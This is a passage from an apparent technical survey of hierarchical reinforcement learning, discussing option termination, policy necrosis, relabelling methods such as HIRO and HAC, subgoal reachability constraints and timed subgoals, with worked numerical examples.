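The size of the difference depends on the exploration bonus. Option-critic instead explores by picking a random option a fixed fraction of the time, so it keeps losing reward at a steady rate even if every option ends after one step. The example also has only one state, so continuing an option cannot take the agent anywhere new.

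In the maze experiments, Liu and Jing trained 350 agents for each setting and compared learned termination with options forced to end after every step. When the reward at the goal was 1, agents with two options took 12 to 24 percent fewer steps with learned termination in all five versions of the maze. With four options, the step counts were within 5 percent of each other. With eight, agents took 11 to 37 percent more steps with learned termination. These figures come from the last 100 training episodes, when the agents were still exploring.

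A cleaner test gave a reward of −1 per step and calculated the trained agents' expected route length exactly. Agents with learned termination took 962 steps with one option and 117 with eight, while agents with one-step options took 963 and 122. The difference between the two was within the uncertainty at every number of options. Adding options therefore helped about as much when each option lasted only one step.

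This is hard to reconcile with *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, where agents that chose an option at every step from the start of training learned much less effectively. How much committing to an option matters in this maze may depend on training details.

### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing trace the benefit of extra options to a fault inside each option. In the original maze experiments, an option's policy turns a preference for each action into a probability, and small differences in preference produce large differences in probability. The learning rate is 0.25 and the temperature, which controls this sensitivity, is 0.001, so an action's advantage is multiplied by $0.25/0.001 = 250$ before it affects the choice. With four equally likely actions, one update with an advantage of 0.008 raises the sampled action's probability from 25 to about 71 percent.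 An advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 99.9 percent.

After that, the agent rarely tries the other three actions in that state, and updates for the chosen action shrink to almost nothing. Since early value estimates are poor, the choice is close to arbitrary. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. They count an option as necrotic in a state if it has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take. In a version of the maze where half of all moves were jumps to a random cell, a typical option was necrotic in 59 percent of the states.

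More options did not lower that rate. With eight options, each was still necrotic in about 59 percent of states on average, but the share of states where every option was necrotic fell from 59 to 3.9 percent. If the failures had been independent, that share would have been about 1.5 percent. Eight options were therefore about as likely to include a non-necrotic one as six independent options, or as four in the version with a reward only at the goal. With eight options, the high-level policy picked a necrotic one in 43 percent of states even though a better one was available.

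To test the explanation, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, copied each one, and trained both copies for another 500. One copy continued as before, and the other took a random action 10 percent of the time. They then tested both copies without those random actions. The table shows the expected number of steps to the goal, averaged over the five mazes.

| Number of options | No added exploration | 10 percent random actions in later training |
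|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

Agents with one option and some exploration did as well as agents with eight options and no exploration, and exploration improved all 350 single-option agents. Once the agents explored, adding options made them slightly worse. Exploration also helped neural-network versions in two continuous mazes. With one option and no exploration, these agents took close to the limit of 1,000 steps, and exploration cut that to between 156 and 299, depending on the method and the maze.

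### The case for learned termination

Johnson and Weitzenfeld offer the most direct evidence on the other side. In their four-room maze, agents with learned termination converged after about 118,000 steps, and agents whose options always ended after one step took about 173,000. The final routes were equally long, so the gain was in learning speed. However, agents with no margin converged after only about 92,000 steps, even though their options also ended up about one step long. The benefit may therefore come from longer options early in training, or from some other difference between the two versions.

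Options can also learn to end in sensible places. Bacon and colleagues' agents were more likely to end options near the doorways of the maze, though nobody had specified that doorways mattered. Such endings make the behaviour easier to interpret, but Liu and Jing's results suggest that they need not raise the reward.

Option-critic with the gap-based cost beat option-critic without a cost by about seven steps in the maze. Ammoura and colleagues did not test agents with added exploration inside the options, so their comparison cannot show whether the gain came from better option endings or reduced necrosis.

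Liu and Jing analyse only termination functions trained to maximise return, with no penalty for high-level decisions. When those decisions take a lot of computation, ending options after every step is wasteful even if it earns the same reward. The deliberation cost adds a penalty for that computation to the objective, while the termination critic's objective favours endings that are easy to plan with. Liu and Jing describe both as stopgaps that limit the drift without removing its cause, and leave open whether either can be proved to help.

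## Training a high-level policy while the low level keeps changing

A high-level policy learns what a choice is worth from the results of earlier choices. While the low-level policy is still learning, those results go out of date. Suppose the household robot tried to open the cupboard 100 times early in training and succeeded 20 times. After more practice, it succeeds on 90 of every 100 attempts. If the high-level policy learns from an equal mix of old and new attempts, it estimates a 55 percent chance of success, which matches neither the early rate nor the current one.

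This error can change what the robot does. By the earlier formula, standing in front of the closed cupboard is worth 0.49 if the door opens on 90 percent of attempts and 0.43 if it opens on 55 percent. If setting off for the cup on the far table is worth 0.45, the robot should open the cupboard, but with the mixed estimate of 0.43 it goes to the table instead. It then stops trying the cupboard, so nothing corrects the estimate.

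If the agent discarded its old attempts, it would have to collect more experience. Off-policy methods, which keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, usually need far less interaction with the environment than on-policy methods, which learn only from what the current policy has just done. Nachum and colleagues point out that earlier goal-setting hierarchies generally had to train on-policy because old experience misled the high level.

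### How this differs from other kinds of drift

In flat reinforcement learning, an agent's value estimates must also keep changing, because the states it reaches become more valuable as it improves. But its recorded primitive steps stay accurate, whereas the high-level records in a hierarchy go out of date as the low-level policy changes. For example, the record "chose the cupboard, door stayed shut" describes the result of a low-level policy that has since changed.

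If the environment itself changes, for example because the cupboard's hinge rusts, the recorded motor commands also become misleading, and the agent has no record of what changed. When only the low-level policy has changed, the environment still responds to each motor command as before, and the agent can check exactly what that policy would do now. The drift also stops once the low-level policy stops changing.

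*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) points out that low-level policies also explore, often by adding random noise to their actions. A subgoal may therefore lead somewhere different on each attempt, even if the underlying policy hasn't changed.

Some designs avoid part of the problem by learning from primitive steps, as intra-option learning does. Nachum and colleagues built a version of option-critic that did this for their simulated robots, but could not get it to work reasonably well. They suspected this was because its options learned only from the task reward.

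Changes in the high-level policy can also cause drift at the low level. Henaff and colleagues reduce this drift by using independent option targets, but their high-level policy still has to learn about options that are changing.

### Relabelling old goals

HIRO keeps old experience but changes the goal attached to it. Each high-level record contains the states and actions of a $c$-step stretch, the goal in force, the total task reward and the state where the stretch ended. Before training on a record, HIRO looks for a goal that would make today's low-level policy take the recorded actions. The score of a candidate goal $\tilde g_t$ is

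$$\log \pi_L(a_{t:t+c-1} \mid s_{t:t+c-1}, \tilde g_{t:t+c-1}) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\big\lVert a_i - \pi_L(s_i,\tilde g_i)\big\rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded action, and $\pi_L(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is the action the current low-level policy would choose in the recorded state, before any exploration noise. HIRO computes the later goals $\tilde g_{t+1}, \tilde g_{t+2}, \dots$ from the first by its usual rule of subtracting the progress made. It then replaces the original goal with the highest-scoring candidate.

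Suppose a robot arm was told to move 30 centimetres forward early in training. It moved 8 centimetres, then 4, and the two-step stretch ended. Today's low-level policy covers half the remaining distance at each step. Here is how three candidate goals would score, leaving out the constant:

| Candidate goal | Today's first move | Today's second move | Sum of squared differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
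| 30 (the original) | 15 | 11 | 98 | −49 |
| 12 (the distance covered) | 6 | 2 | 8 | −4 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

HIRO would relabel the record with a goal of 16. The high-level policy then learns that a goal of 16 moves the arm 12 centimetres, as it would with the current low-level policy.

Searching every possible goal would take too long, so HIRO scores ten: the original goal, the change in state that actually occurred, and eight random goals scattered around that change. Even the best of the ten may fit poorly. For example, an untrained robot's flailing may not match what the current policy would do for any goal.

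Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original goal and weighting each record by how likely its actions are under the current low-level policy, relative to the policy that took them. This is correct on average, but the weight is a product of one ratio per step. Over ten steps, a constant ratio of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.11, and a constant ratio of 1.25 gives 9.3. A few records can therefore dominate training, and the method did not work well in practice.

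HIRO was tested on the simulated ant robot. In Ant Maze, the robot had to walk around a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it had to go around a block and push it aside, because walking straight ahead would wedge the block in the way. In Ant Fall, it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. Scores on these three tasks are success rates, while the score in Ant Gather is apples collected minus bombs hit. The table shows the score of the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs, with standard errors.

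| Task | HIRO | Skills trained first, then frozen (SNN4HRL) | Re-creation of FuN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 1.92 ± 0.52 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Ant Maze | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Ant Push | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Ant Fall | 0.66 ± 0.07 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

HIRO trained for 10 million steps and the frozen-skill method for 40 million. These systems differ in many ways, so the table is weak evidence about relabelling itself. Comparing HIRO with and without relabelling is cleaner. The version without it did quite well overall, but relabelling brought a significant benefit on Ant Push and Ant Fall, the harder tasks. Nachum and colleagues also tried training HIRO's low-level policy for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This beat relabelling on Ant Gather, which they took as a sign that relabelling is still an imperfect correction.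 Freezing hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, because the robot needed to learn new movements as it reached new parts of the map.

### Treating the state reached as the subgoal

Levy and colleagues' system, HAC, trains each level as if the levels below it were already optimal. An optimal low-level policy reaches any subgoal within its range, so HAC rewrites a missed subgoal as the state the robot reached. In the example above, HAC would record a goal of 12 that moved the arm 12 centimetres, whereas HIRO would record a goal of 16. HIRO's record describes the current low-level policy, while HAC's describes the one that training should eventually produce, so HAC's doesn't go out of date when the low level improves.

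The high-level reward has to be independent of the low-level policy too. HAC gives −1 for every subgoal that doesn't complete the task and 0 for one that does, regardless of the path the low level takes. The high-level policy therefore learns to use as few subgoals as possible, but it can't learn that one route between two subgoals is more dangerous than another.

Successes are rare early in training, so HAC also copies its records and changes the final goal in the copies. If the robot was supposed to reach the kitchen but ended up in the hall, the copy lists the hall as the goal. Every sequence then contains at least one success that each level can learn from.

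Rewriting subgoals can mislead the high-level policy in environments with random events. In Liu and Jing's grid, an agent that walked into the bottom right corner had a 50 percent chance of jumping to the top right. After a jump, HAC would record the top right corner as the subgoal that the agent had chosen and reached. Trained only on such records, the high-level policy would learn that choosing this subgoal always gets the agent there.

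A related problem is that, without a further step, HAC's training records would never include a subgoal too far away for the low level to reach in time. The value network may then give such a subgoal a high value with no data to support it. HAC addresses this with subgoal testing, in which the low-level policy must act without exploration noise for 30 percent of the subgoals it receives. If it misses one of these subgoals, the high-level policy receives an extra record containing the original subgoal and a penalty of $-H$, where $H$ is the maximum number of steps allowed. The discount factor in this record is 0, so the value target is $-H$ wherever the robot ended up.

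Testing affects subgoals in different ways. One that even an optimal low-level policy couldn't reach in $H$ steps only ever appears with the penalty, so its value falls to $-H$. One that the current policy reaches reliably is almost unaffected. If the current policy can't reach a subgoal yet but an optimal one could, the value lies between the two. Suppose $H$ is 20, the rewritten records give a subgoal a value of −3, and one record in ten is a penalty. The estimate is then

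$$0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times (-20) = -4.7$$

The high-level policy would choose an equally good subgoal that the low level can already reach. As the low level improves, new tests stop adding penalties and the estimate rises toward −3. But old penalties may stay in the replay buffer for a while, so testing brings back a small part of the original problem.

Without subgoal testing, HAC learned to set subgoals that the low level could not reach. Penalizing every miss, including those caused by exploration noise, also did worse than HAC's method, probably because it taught the high-level policy to choose subgoals that were too close. Three-level agents did better than two-level agents in every task, and two-level agents did better than a flat policy.

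A two-level version of HAC also clearly outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. However, HAC copies its records with new final goals and HIRO did not, so the result doesn't show which way of relabelling subgoals is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares the relabelling methods on a U-shaped ant maze, over at least five runs. Both methods learned faster than no relabelling, and HIRO's did better than HAC's. The paper's own method, which uses a learned model of the environment, did slightly better than HIRO's, but its final performance was sensitive to one of its settings.

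### Training the levels at different speeds

An alternative to relabelling old data is to let the low level learn so much faster than the high level that it has nearly finished adapting before the high-level policy changes much. Manenti and Iannelli proved that this works for an algorithm they call feudal Q-learning, which runs Q-learning on both levels at once. The low-level policy updates after every primitive step using its own reward, while the high-level policy updates every $T$ steps using the task reward collected over those steps.

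If $\alpha_n$ is the low-level step size at update $n$ and $\beta_n$ is the high-level one, the proof requires

$$\frac{\beta_n}{\alpha_n} \to 0$$

By default in the experiments, the low-level step size started about 19 times as large as the high-level one, and the ratio would be about 56 by the millionth update. As the ratio grows, the high-level policy becomes almost constant relative to the low-level updates, so the low-level values settle at the best response to it. The high-level policy in turn learns as if the low level were always at its best response.

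Under these conditions, both sets of values stay bounded and converge with probability 1. The resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither level can gain by changing its policy alone. Manenti and Iannelli show that this is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the high-level policy does as well as it can given that the low-level policy will respond by maximizing its own reward. That reward is whatever the designer chose, so the pair may still earn less than the flat optimum.

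The proof has several other assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and goals, and the rewards are bounded. This excludes the continuous robot tasks used to test HIRO and HAC.
- The agent learns only from data that its current policies have just produced, so it cannot use a replay buffer.
- Small changes in the values cause only small changes in the policies. A rule that usually picks the best action and sometimes a random one breaks this condition, because a tiny change in value can switch the best action.
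- Both policies try every choice in every state infinitely often, but gradually become greedy.

Under the last assumption, the robot must keep trying to open the cupboard, so it keeps practising instead of only walking to the far table and never improving at the cupboard. With limited training time, however, it may not practise enough.

If the high level learns slowly, its estimates lag behind the low level's current abilities. Suppose the cupboard success rate climbs steadily from 20 to 90 percent over 1,000 attempts, and the high-level estimate moves 1 percent of the way toward each new result. The estimate will lag about 7 points behind the true rate. If it moves 10 percent of the way instead, the lag is less than 1 point, but chance typically shifts the estimate by about 11 points when the success rate is near 50 percent. The high-level policy may then keep changing its choices before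 the low level has learned to carry them out.

In a small grid world, Manenti and Iannelli found that a faster high level usually made the whole agent converge sooner, but the agent failed to reach the best policy when the high level was too fast. With a suitable speed, the agent reached the same total reward as flat Q-learning after about 886 episodes. They ran each setting only five times and did not tune the other settings.

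HIRO also updates its low-level policy every step and its high-level policy every ten steps. But the proof doesn't apply to HIRO, because the ratio between these rates is fixed and the updates use old data and neural networks.

### A low level that cannot change

The drift disappears if the low level is fixed. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for teams of simulated vehicles and drones. At regular intervals, a learned high-level policy gives each vehicle a nearby target position. A fixed formula steers the vehicle toward the target and removes any part of the movement that would bring it too close to an obstacle or another vehicle.

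Because the formula has no learnable parameters, the probability of each next state, $p(s' \mid s,z)$, depends only on the environment and the high-level choice $z$, so it stays the same throughout training. Guo and colleagues call this stationarity by construction. A standard learning method can therefore train the high-level policy as if there were no hierarchy.

This holds when $z$ is the combined choice of the whole team. But each vehicle chooses its own target while the others are still learning, so the result of one vehicle's choice can still drift. A shared value estimate uses the state of the whole team during training to help with this.

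Compared with using the fixed controller alone, learned targets raised the success rate from 43 to 94 percent in one drone task and from 49 to 87 percent in a task with ground vehicles, but only from 71 to 72 percent in another. These comparisons measure the benefit of learning the high level. Guo and colleagues did not test a learned low level, so their results don't show how much stationarity helped.

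Like a frozen skill, the fixed controller can't improve with practice. It also needs equations for how the vehicle moves, which are hard to write down when a robot pushes or grips things. Guo and colleagues say their method is less suitable for handling or transporting objects, which would include opening a cupboard.

Designers can also fix only part of the low level. Klissarov and colleagues point out that a language model can write an option's reward function before training. The policy still changes as it learns, while the option's goal stays fixed.

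### Initiation sets that shrink

Old results can also distort an option's initiation set. An agent can learn this set by running the option from different states, labelling each state with success or failure, and training a classifier on those labels. This works if the option's policy is fixed, but *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, describes how the labels can become outdated while the policy is still learning.

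Suppose the robot is bad at opening the cupboard from the left early in training. The classifier learns that the option usually fails there, so the agent stops starting it from the left. The option then gets no practice there and never improves, and the old failures stay in the data. The initiation set can shrink wherever the option performs badly at first, even in places where a little more practice would have made it reliable. Eventually the agent may stop using the option and use only primitive actions.

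Bagaria and colleagues first correct the out-of-date labels by training a separate estimate, $\mathcal{V}(s)$, of the chance that the option's current policy will succeed from state $s$. They update it much like a value function, setting the chance of success in one state to the average chance over possible next states. Like intra-option learning, this method can use old data to evaluate the current policy. It can also give credit to the good part of a run that failed later.

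The agent can use $\mathcal{V}(s)$ directly as the initiation set by including every state where it is above a threshold. Alternatively, it can use $\mathcal{V}(s)$ to weight the classifier's training examples:

$$w(s) = Y\,\mathcal{V}(s) + (1-Y)\big(1-\mathcal{V}(s)\big)$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Take the 200 cupboard attempts from the start of this section, with 110 successes and 90 failures. If $\mathcal{V}$ is 0.9, each success has a weight of 0.9 and each failure 0.1. The weighted success rate is $99/(99+9) \approx 92$ percent, close to the true rate of 90 percent and far from the unweighted 55. But if $\mathcal{V}$ were stuck at 0.2, the weighted rate would be about 23 percent, so the correction is only as good as the estimate.

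Better labels don't help in states that the agent has stopped trying. Bagaria and colleagues therefore add a bonus $B(s)$ to the estimate, so that the initiation set includes every state where $\mathcal{V}(s) + B(s)$ is above the threshold. One version of the bonus is $c/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has started the option there and $c$ is a constant. If the threshold is 0.5, $c$ is 1 and the estimated chance of success from the left is 0.2, the left side stays in the set until the robot has made 12 attempts there. It can stay longer if practice has raised the estimate by then. The other version is larger where the estimate has recently changed, which suggests that the option is still learning there.

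In a four-room maze and on the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the ordinary classifier became less accurate over time because the option improved while its learned initiation set stayed small. Both new methods learned larger, more accurate sets. The bonus was necessary in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but in the small maze $\mathcal{V}$ worked better without it.

The effect on performance depended on how many starting states were good. In a simulated door-opening task, most of the robot's possible grasps could succeed, and even choosing grasps at random was competitive. When the robot had to flip a lever or move a sliding mechanism, few grasps worked, and only the weighted classifier consistently led to success rates above 50 percent. These results come from four runs per method.

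Bagaria and colleagues also added their methods to deep skill chaining, which builds a sequence of options backward from the goal, each ending where the next can start. In an ant maze, the original version failed and the new versions solved the task quickly and reliably. The original had solved this maze in earlier work, but with initiation sets that used only the ant's position. In the new test, all versions had to learn the sets from the full 30-number state. The estimate $\mathcal{V}$ requires a clear definition of success, so it suits options for reaching a goal but not, for example, for running as fast as possible.

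## Subgoals that the low-level policy cannot reach in time

A subgoal is reachable if the current low-level policy can get there from the current state within the allotted steps. If the household robot drives 1 centimetre per step and receives a new subgoal every 100 steps, it can reach a spot 80 centimetres away across an open floor, but no policy could reach a spot 5 metres away in time. A spot 60 centimetres away on the far side of a swing door becomes reachable only once the robot has learned to push through the door.

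Unreachable subgoals disrupt training at both levels. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to reach each subgoal and can travel about a metre in that time. If the high-level policy picks a spot 5 metres away, the robot stops in the same place as it would for a spot 6 or 7 metres away. The high-level policy therefore gets the same reward for many different subgoals, and that reward is usually zero if task rewards are rare. If the low-level policy receives −1 for every step until it arrives, it collects −100 whatever it does, so the reward doesn't distinguish between actions. A distance-based reward like HIRO's does, but it can also drive the robot into a wall between it and the subgoal.

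Some reachable subgoals are useless, such as the place where the robot is already standing. Klissarov and colleagues note that subgoals that are easier than the whole task can help an agent explore, but splitting a task in an unsuitable way can slow learning. A well-chosen subgoal can also be badly described. If it specifies only the gripper's position, the robot may arrive with the cup upside down. Moving subgoals closer solves neither problem.

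The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists impossible subgoals as a practical difficulty and presents HIRO's relabelling as the remedy. But relabelling changes only the records of past choices, and HIRO does not limit which subgoals the high-level policy may choose next.

### Keeping subgoals within k steps

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, limit the high-level policy to nearby subgoals. They measure the distance $d(s,g)$ from a state to a subgoal as the average number of steps that the fastest possible policy needs. Two places on either side of a wall may be 20 centimetres apart in a straight line but 1,200 steps apart by this measure. If the high-level policy chooses a subgoal every $k$ steps, it can choose only those with $d(s,g) \le k$.

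Restricting the high-level policy to subgoals within $k$ steps provably does not reduce the return if the environment is deterministic, every state is reachable from every other, and the low-level policy is optimal. Suppose the best subgoal for a robot is the kitchen, 250 steps away, and $k$ is 100. The high-level policy can instead choose the point the robot would reach after 100 steps on its way there. Any part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so the robot takes the same 100 actions for either subgoal.

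In practice, the high-level policy pays a penalty for subgoals beyond the limit. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\left[\gamma^{t} r^H_{t} - \eta\,\max\!\left(\frac{d(s_t,g_t)}{k}-1,\;0\right)\right]$$

where $t$ counts high-level choices, $r^H_t$ is the task reward collected during each one, and $\eta$ is a weight. With $k = 100$, a subgoal 80 steps away has no penalty and one 250 steps away has a penalty of $1.5\,\eta$.

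Calculating $d$ exactly is about as hard as learning an optimal low-level policy, but the method only depends on whether $d$ is above $k$. The agent keeps a table of the pairs of places it has travelled between in at most $k$ steps, at any stage of training. It then trains a neural network $\psi$ to map each place to a point, so that these pairs end up less than $\epsilon_k$ apart and other pairs end up further apart. The penalty becomes proportional to $\max(\lVert\psi(s)-\psi(g)\rVert-\epsilon_k,\,0)$.

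Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds and three ant tasks, with five runs each. It learned faster than HIRO and reached higher final scores on four of the five tasks. The two performed about the same on the fifth, a maze with frequent rewards. A version with a perfect table did no better, so the learned table was accurate enough. A version that gave the high-level policy a negative reward for distant subgoals, much like HAC's subgoal testing, did worse. The gradient of the penalty gives the direction in which to move the subgoal, in addition to marking a particular choice as bad, which is all a negative reward does.

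The table limits the method to simple goals, such as the map positions used in these tests. A map of 20 by 20 squares has 160,000 pairs of squares, and adding 20 possible heights for a gripper raises that to 64 million. The limit on subgoals also rules out only those that no policy could reach in $k$ steps, so it can allow ones that the current policy would miss.

Random events complicate the definition of the limit. Suppose the robot reaches the next floor in 50 steps if a lift is waiting, which happens 10 percent of the time, and in 350 steps otherwise. The average is 320 steps, so a limit of 100 rules out the next floor even though the robot sometimes gets there in 50. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a wider region containing every subgoal that some policy has any chance of reaching within $k$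 steps. The paper includes a proof that restricting subgoals to this region loses only a bounded amount of value, which depends on how random the environment is. The wider region would also allow the robot to aim for the next floor when no lift is waiting.

### Correcting both levels by how far the robot gets

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*, argue that earlier methods made one level adapt to the other. If the high-level policy adapts to what the low-level policy already does, the agent can get stuck near its starting point. If the low-level policy must follow whatever it receives, it may fail repeatedly and learn little. Their method, BrHPO, corrects both levels using the share of the distance that remains when the time for a subgoal runs out:

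$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\text{distance to the subgoal at the end}}{\text{distance to the subgoal at the start}}$$

The score $\mathcal{R}$ is the robot's final distance from its subgoal divided by its starting distance, so lower is better. A robot that starts 10 metres away and finishes 3 metres away scores 0.3. One that starts 5 metres away and finishes 2 metres away scores 0.4, which is worse, although it ends up closer. The high-level policy's training loss includes a penalty of $\lambda_1\mathcal{R}$, but its value estimates use only the task reward. The low-level policy's reward at each step is reduced by $\lambda_2\mathcal{R}$.

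By convention, $\mathcal{R}$ has its best value, 0, when the subgoal is the robot's current position, even though that subgoal is the least useful. Only the task reward encourages the high-level policy to choose more distant subgoals. In the experiments, a very large $\lambda_1$ made the high-level policy explore less, and a very small one made it choose subgoals without accounting for what the low-level policy could do.

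BrHPO did better than HIRO, three other hierarchical methods and a flat method on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. On the ant maze, it succeeded about 90 percent of the time whether subgoals lasted 5, 10, 20 or 50 steps. Removing the high-level correction reduced performance more than removing the low-level one, which suggests that choosing suitable subgoals mattered more than trying harder to reach them. Training on the ant maze took 12.8 hours, compared with 16.7 for HIRO and 10.6 for the flat method.

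The trained agents still missed many of their subgoals. On average, 13 percent of the distance to the subgoal remained when a robot arm had to reach a point, and 33 percent when the ant had to push a block aside. A subgoal can therefore be useful as a direction even if the robot never reaches it. However, this measure uses straight-line distance, so a robot that drives up to a wall scores well if its subgoal is just behind the wall. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mistake by measuring distance in steps.

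Luo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much return the learned policies can lose compared with optimal ones. The limit falls as $\mathcal{R}$ falls, but it is too loose to explain the results. With their discount factor of 0.99 and subgoals lasting 20 steps, the limit is about 65,000 times the largest reward per step, even if the low-level policy is optimal and $\mathcal{R}$ is 0, while the total discounted return cannot exceed 100 times that reward.

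### Recording failures as failures

HAC rewrites missed subgoals, which can hide that a subgoal was unreachable, so it also needs subgoal testing. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strict Subgoal Execution* that this rewriting leads the high-level policy to keep choosing ineffective subgoals and waste many decisions.

Their system plans a route to each subgoal through a graph of landmarks, which the low-level policy visits in order. Suppose the high-level policy sends the robot to the far table, and the robot gets to the end of the corridor but fails at the next doorway. The system stores two records:

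- The far table was the subgoal, the reward was 0, and the episode ended there. The high-level policy therefore learns that this choice forfeits all later reward.
- The end of the corridor was the subgoal, and the robot reached it and collected whatever reward it had earned by then.

If the robot reaches the far table, the system stores that as an ordinary success. The failure record discourages a choice only when success would bring a positive reward. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, a record that ends immediately with a reward of 0 would make failure look like the best outcome.

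Recording failures this way can make the high-level policy too cautious, much as early failures can shrink an option's initiation set. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a separate exploration policy that picks the final goal, the subgoal that currently looks best, or a place the agent has rarely visited, each a third of the time. They also increase the weight of links in the graph where the low-level policy often fails, so later routes avoid them. They report higher success rates and faster learning than earlier methods on a range of long tasks. In simple settings, the trained high-level policy often chooses the final goal straight away, so the route is divided up mostly by planning over the graph.

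### What a goal description leaves out

A high-level policy can only set subgoals that its goal format can represent. Using the complete state as the goal loses no information, but if the robot sees through a camera, the high-level policy must generate a whole target image. A short description is easier to generate but may omit something important.

Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much an incomplete description can cost. They compare the best high-level policy that is limited to the available goals with one that can choose any behaviour lasting $c$ steps. Suppose that for every state and every such behaviour, some goal makes the low-level policy produce nearly the same future states. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest mismatch, on a scale from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The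 loss in value from any state is then at most $C\epsilon$, where

$$C = \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{c})}\,R_{max}$$

and $R_{max}$ is the largest reward per step. (This is a simplified form of their constant.)

The mismatch is a weighted average over the $c$ steps, and the last step has a weight of $\gamma^{c-1}$, which is about 91 percent when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 10$. The mismatch therefore depends mostly on where the behaviour ends. If the mismatch is at most $\epsilon$, the loss is at most $C\epsilon$, where $C$ is about 2,070 times $R_{max}$ for these values. Two policies' values can differ by at most 200 times $R_{max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.1. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 times $R_{max}$, the mismatch would have to be below 0.005.

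The condition is also stricter than most tasks need, because it covers every behaviour, including useless ones. If goals specify only the gripper's position, the high-level policy cannot choose whether the cup arrives upright or tipped over. This makes $\epsilon$ large even in a task where the cup is empty and its angle doesn't matter. The bound also assumes that the low-level policy is as good as possible at pursuing each goal, so it covers only the performance lost because of how goals are described, not because the low-level policy lacks skill.

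Nachum and colleagues turned the bound into a training method. One network describes states, and another predicts the description of the future state from the current state and the next $c$ actions. Training brings each prediction close to the states that followed and pushes it away from randomly chosen ones. They tested the method on ant tasks, training the networks alongside the hierarchy in ten runs of 10 million steps each. Only this method came close to the results of using the ant's true position as the goal. Most alternatives, which included using the whole observation and learning the description from the task reward, made no progress. In a task where the ant had to push a block through a maze, the learned description depended more on the block's position than on the ant's.

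If the description keeps changing during training, so does the meaning of each goal, which is another source of non-stationarity. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by learning a range of possible descriptions instead of a single one. It reports more stable subgoals, better final performance and low-level policies that transfer between tasks.

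### Subgoals with a deadline

If other objects are moving, when a robot reaches a subgoal can matter as much as whether it does. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) introduces Tennis2D, a task in which a simulated arm must use a racket to hit a ball so that it lands in a target area.

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) ends each subgoal as soon as the low-level policy reaches it, and its reward favours reaching it quickly. Suppose a robot arm has to hit a ball that will be within reach in 60 steps of 10 milliseconds. Early in training, the arm takes 60 steps to bring the racket into position and hits the ball. After more practice it takes 40 steps, so the racket arrives 0.2 seconds too early. The high-level policy must then find a new sequence of subgoals, which stops working when the arm becomes faster again.

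Relabelling does not solve this. HAC correctly records where the racket ended up, but the ball's position at that moment depends on how long the arm took. Goals could include the ball's position, but the high-level policy would then have to learn how the ball moves to set achievable subgoals.

HiTS gives the low-level policy a target state and a number of steps, $\Delta t$. The low-level policy observes how many steps remain and keeps control until they run out. It then receives a reward of 1 if it is close to the target and 0 otherwise, so arriving early earns nothing extra. The high-level policy receives a small penalty for each subgoal, much like a deliberation cost.

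Gürtler and colleagues prove that, with HAC's relabelling, the high-level records fit a single SMDP that does not change as the low-level policy learns. The proof assumes that the agent has no influence on the rest of the world. The racket breaks this assumption when it hits the ball, but the contact is brief. If a subgoal ends at the moment of contact, the assumption still holds before and after. During training, the nearest subgoal deadline moved closer to the contact, and the agent set more subgoals around the contact than at other times.

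HiTS succeeded on about 40 percent of Tennis2D attempts within 20 million steps. HAC returned a small fraction of the balls at first, but its performance fell after about 1.5 million steps. Results varied widely between runs. The averages cover 30 runs for HiTS but only 25 for HAC and 5 for a flat method, because the other runs became unstable.

In another task, the agent had to set a platform moving at the right moment to use it later. HiTS succeeded about 86 percent of the time and HAC about 40 percent. Adding a clock to HAC's states and subgoals made HAC perform worse. If the arm or vehicle missed a deadline, the low-level policy kept pursuing a subgoal whose time had passed until it ran out of steps. In a third task, a ship had to wait before unfurling its sails to reach a drawbridge just after the bridge opened. HAC's fast low-level policy could not reproduce the wait, and HAC did worse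 than the flat method.

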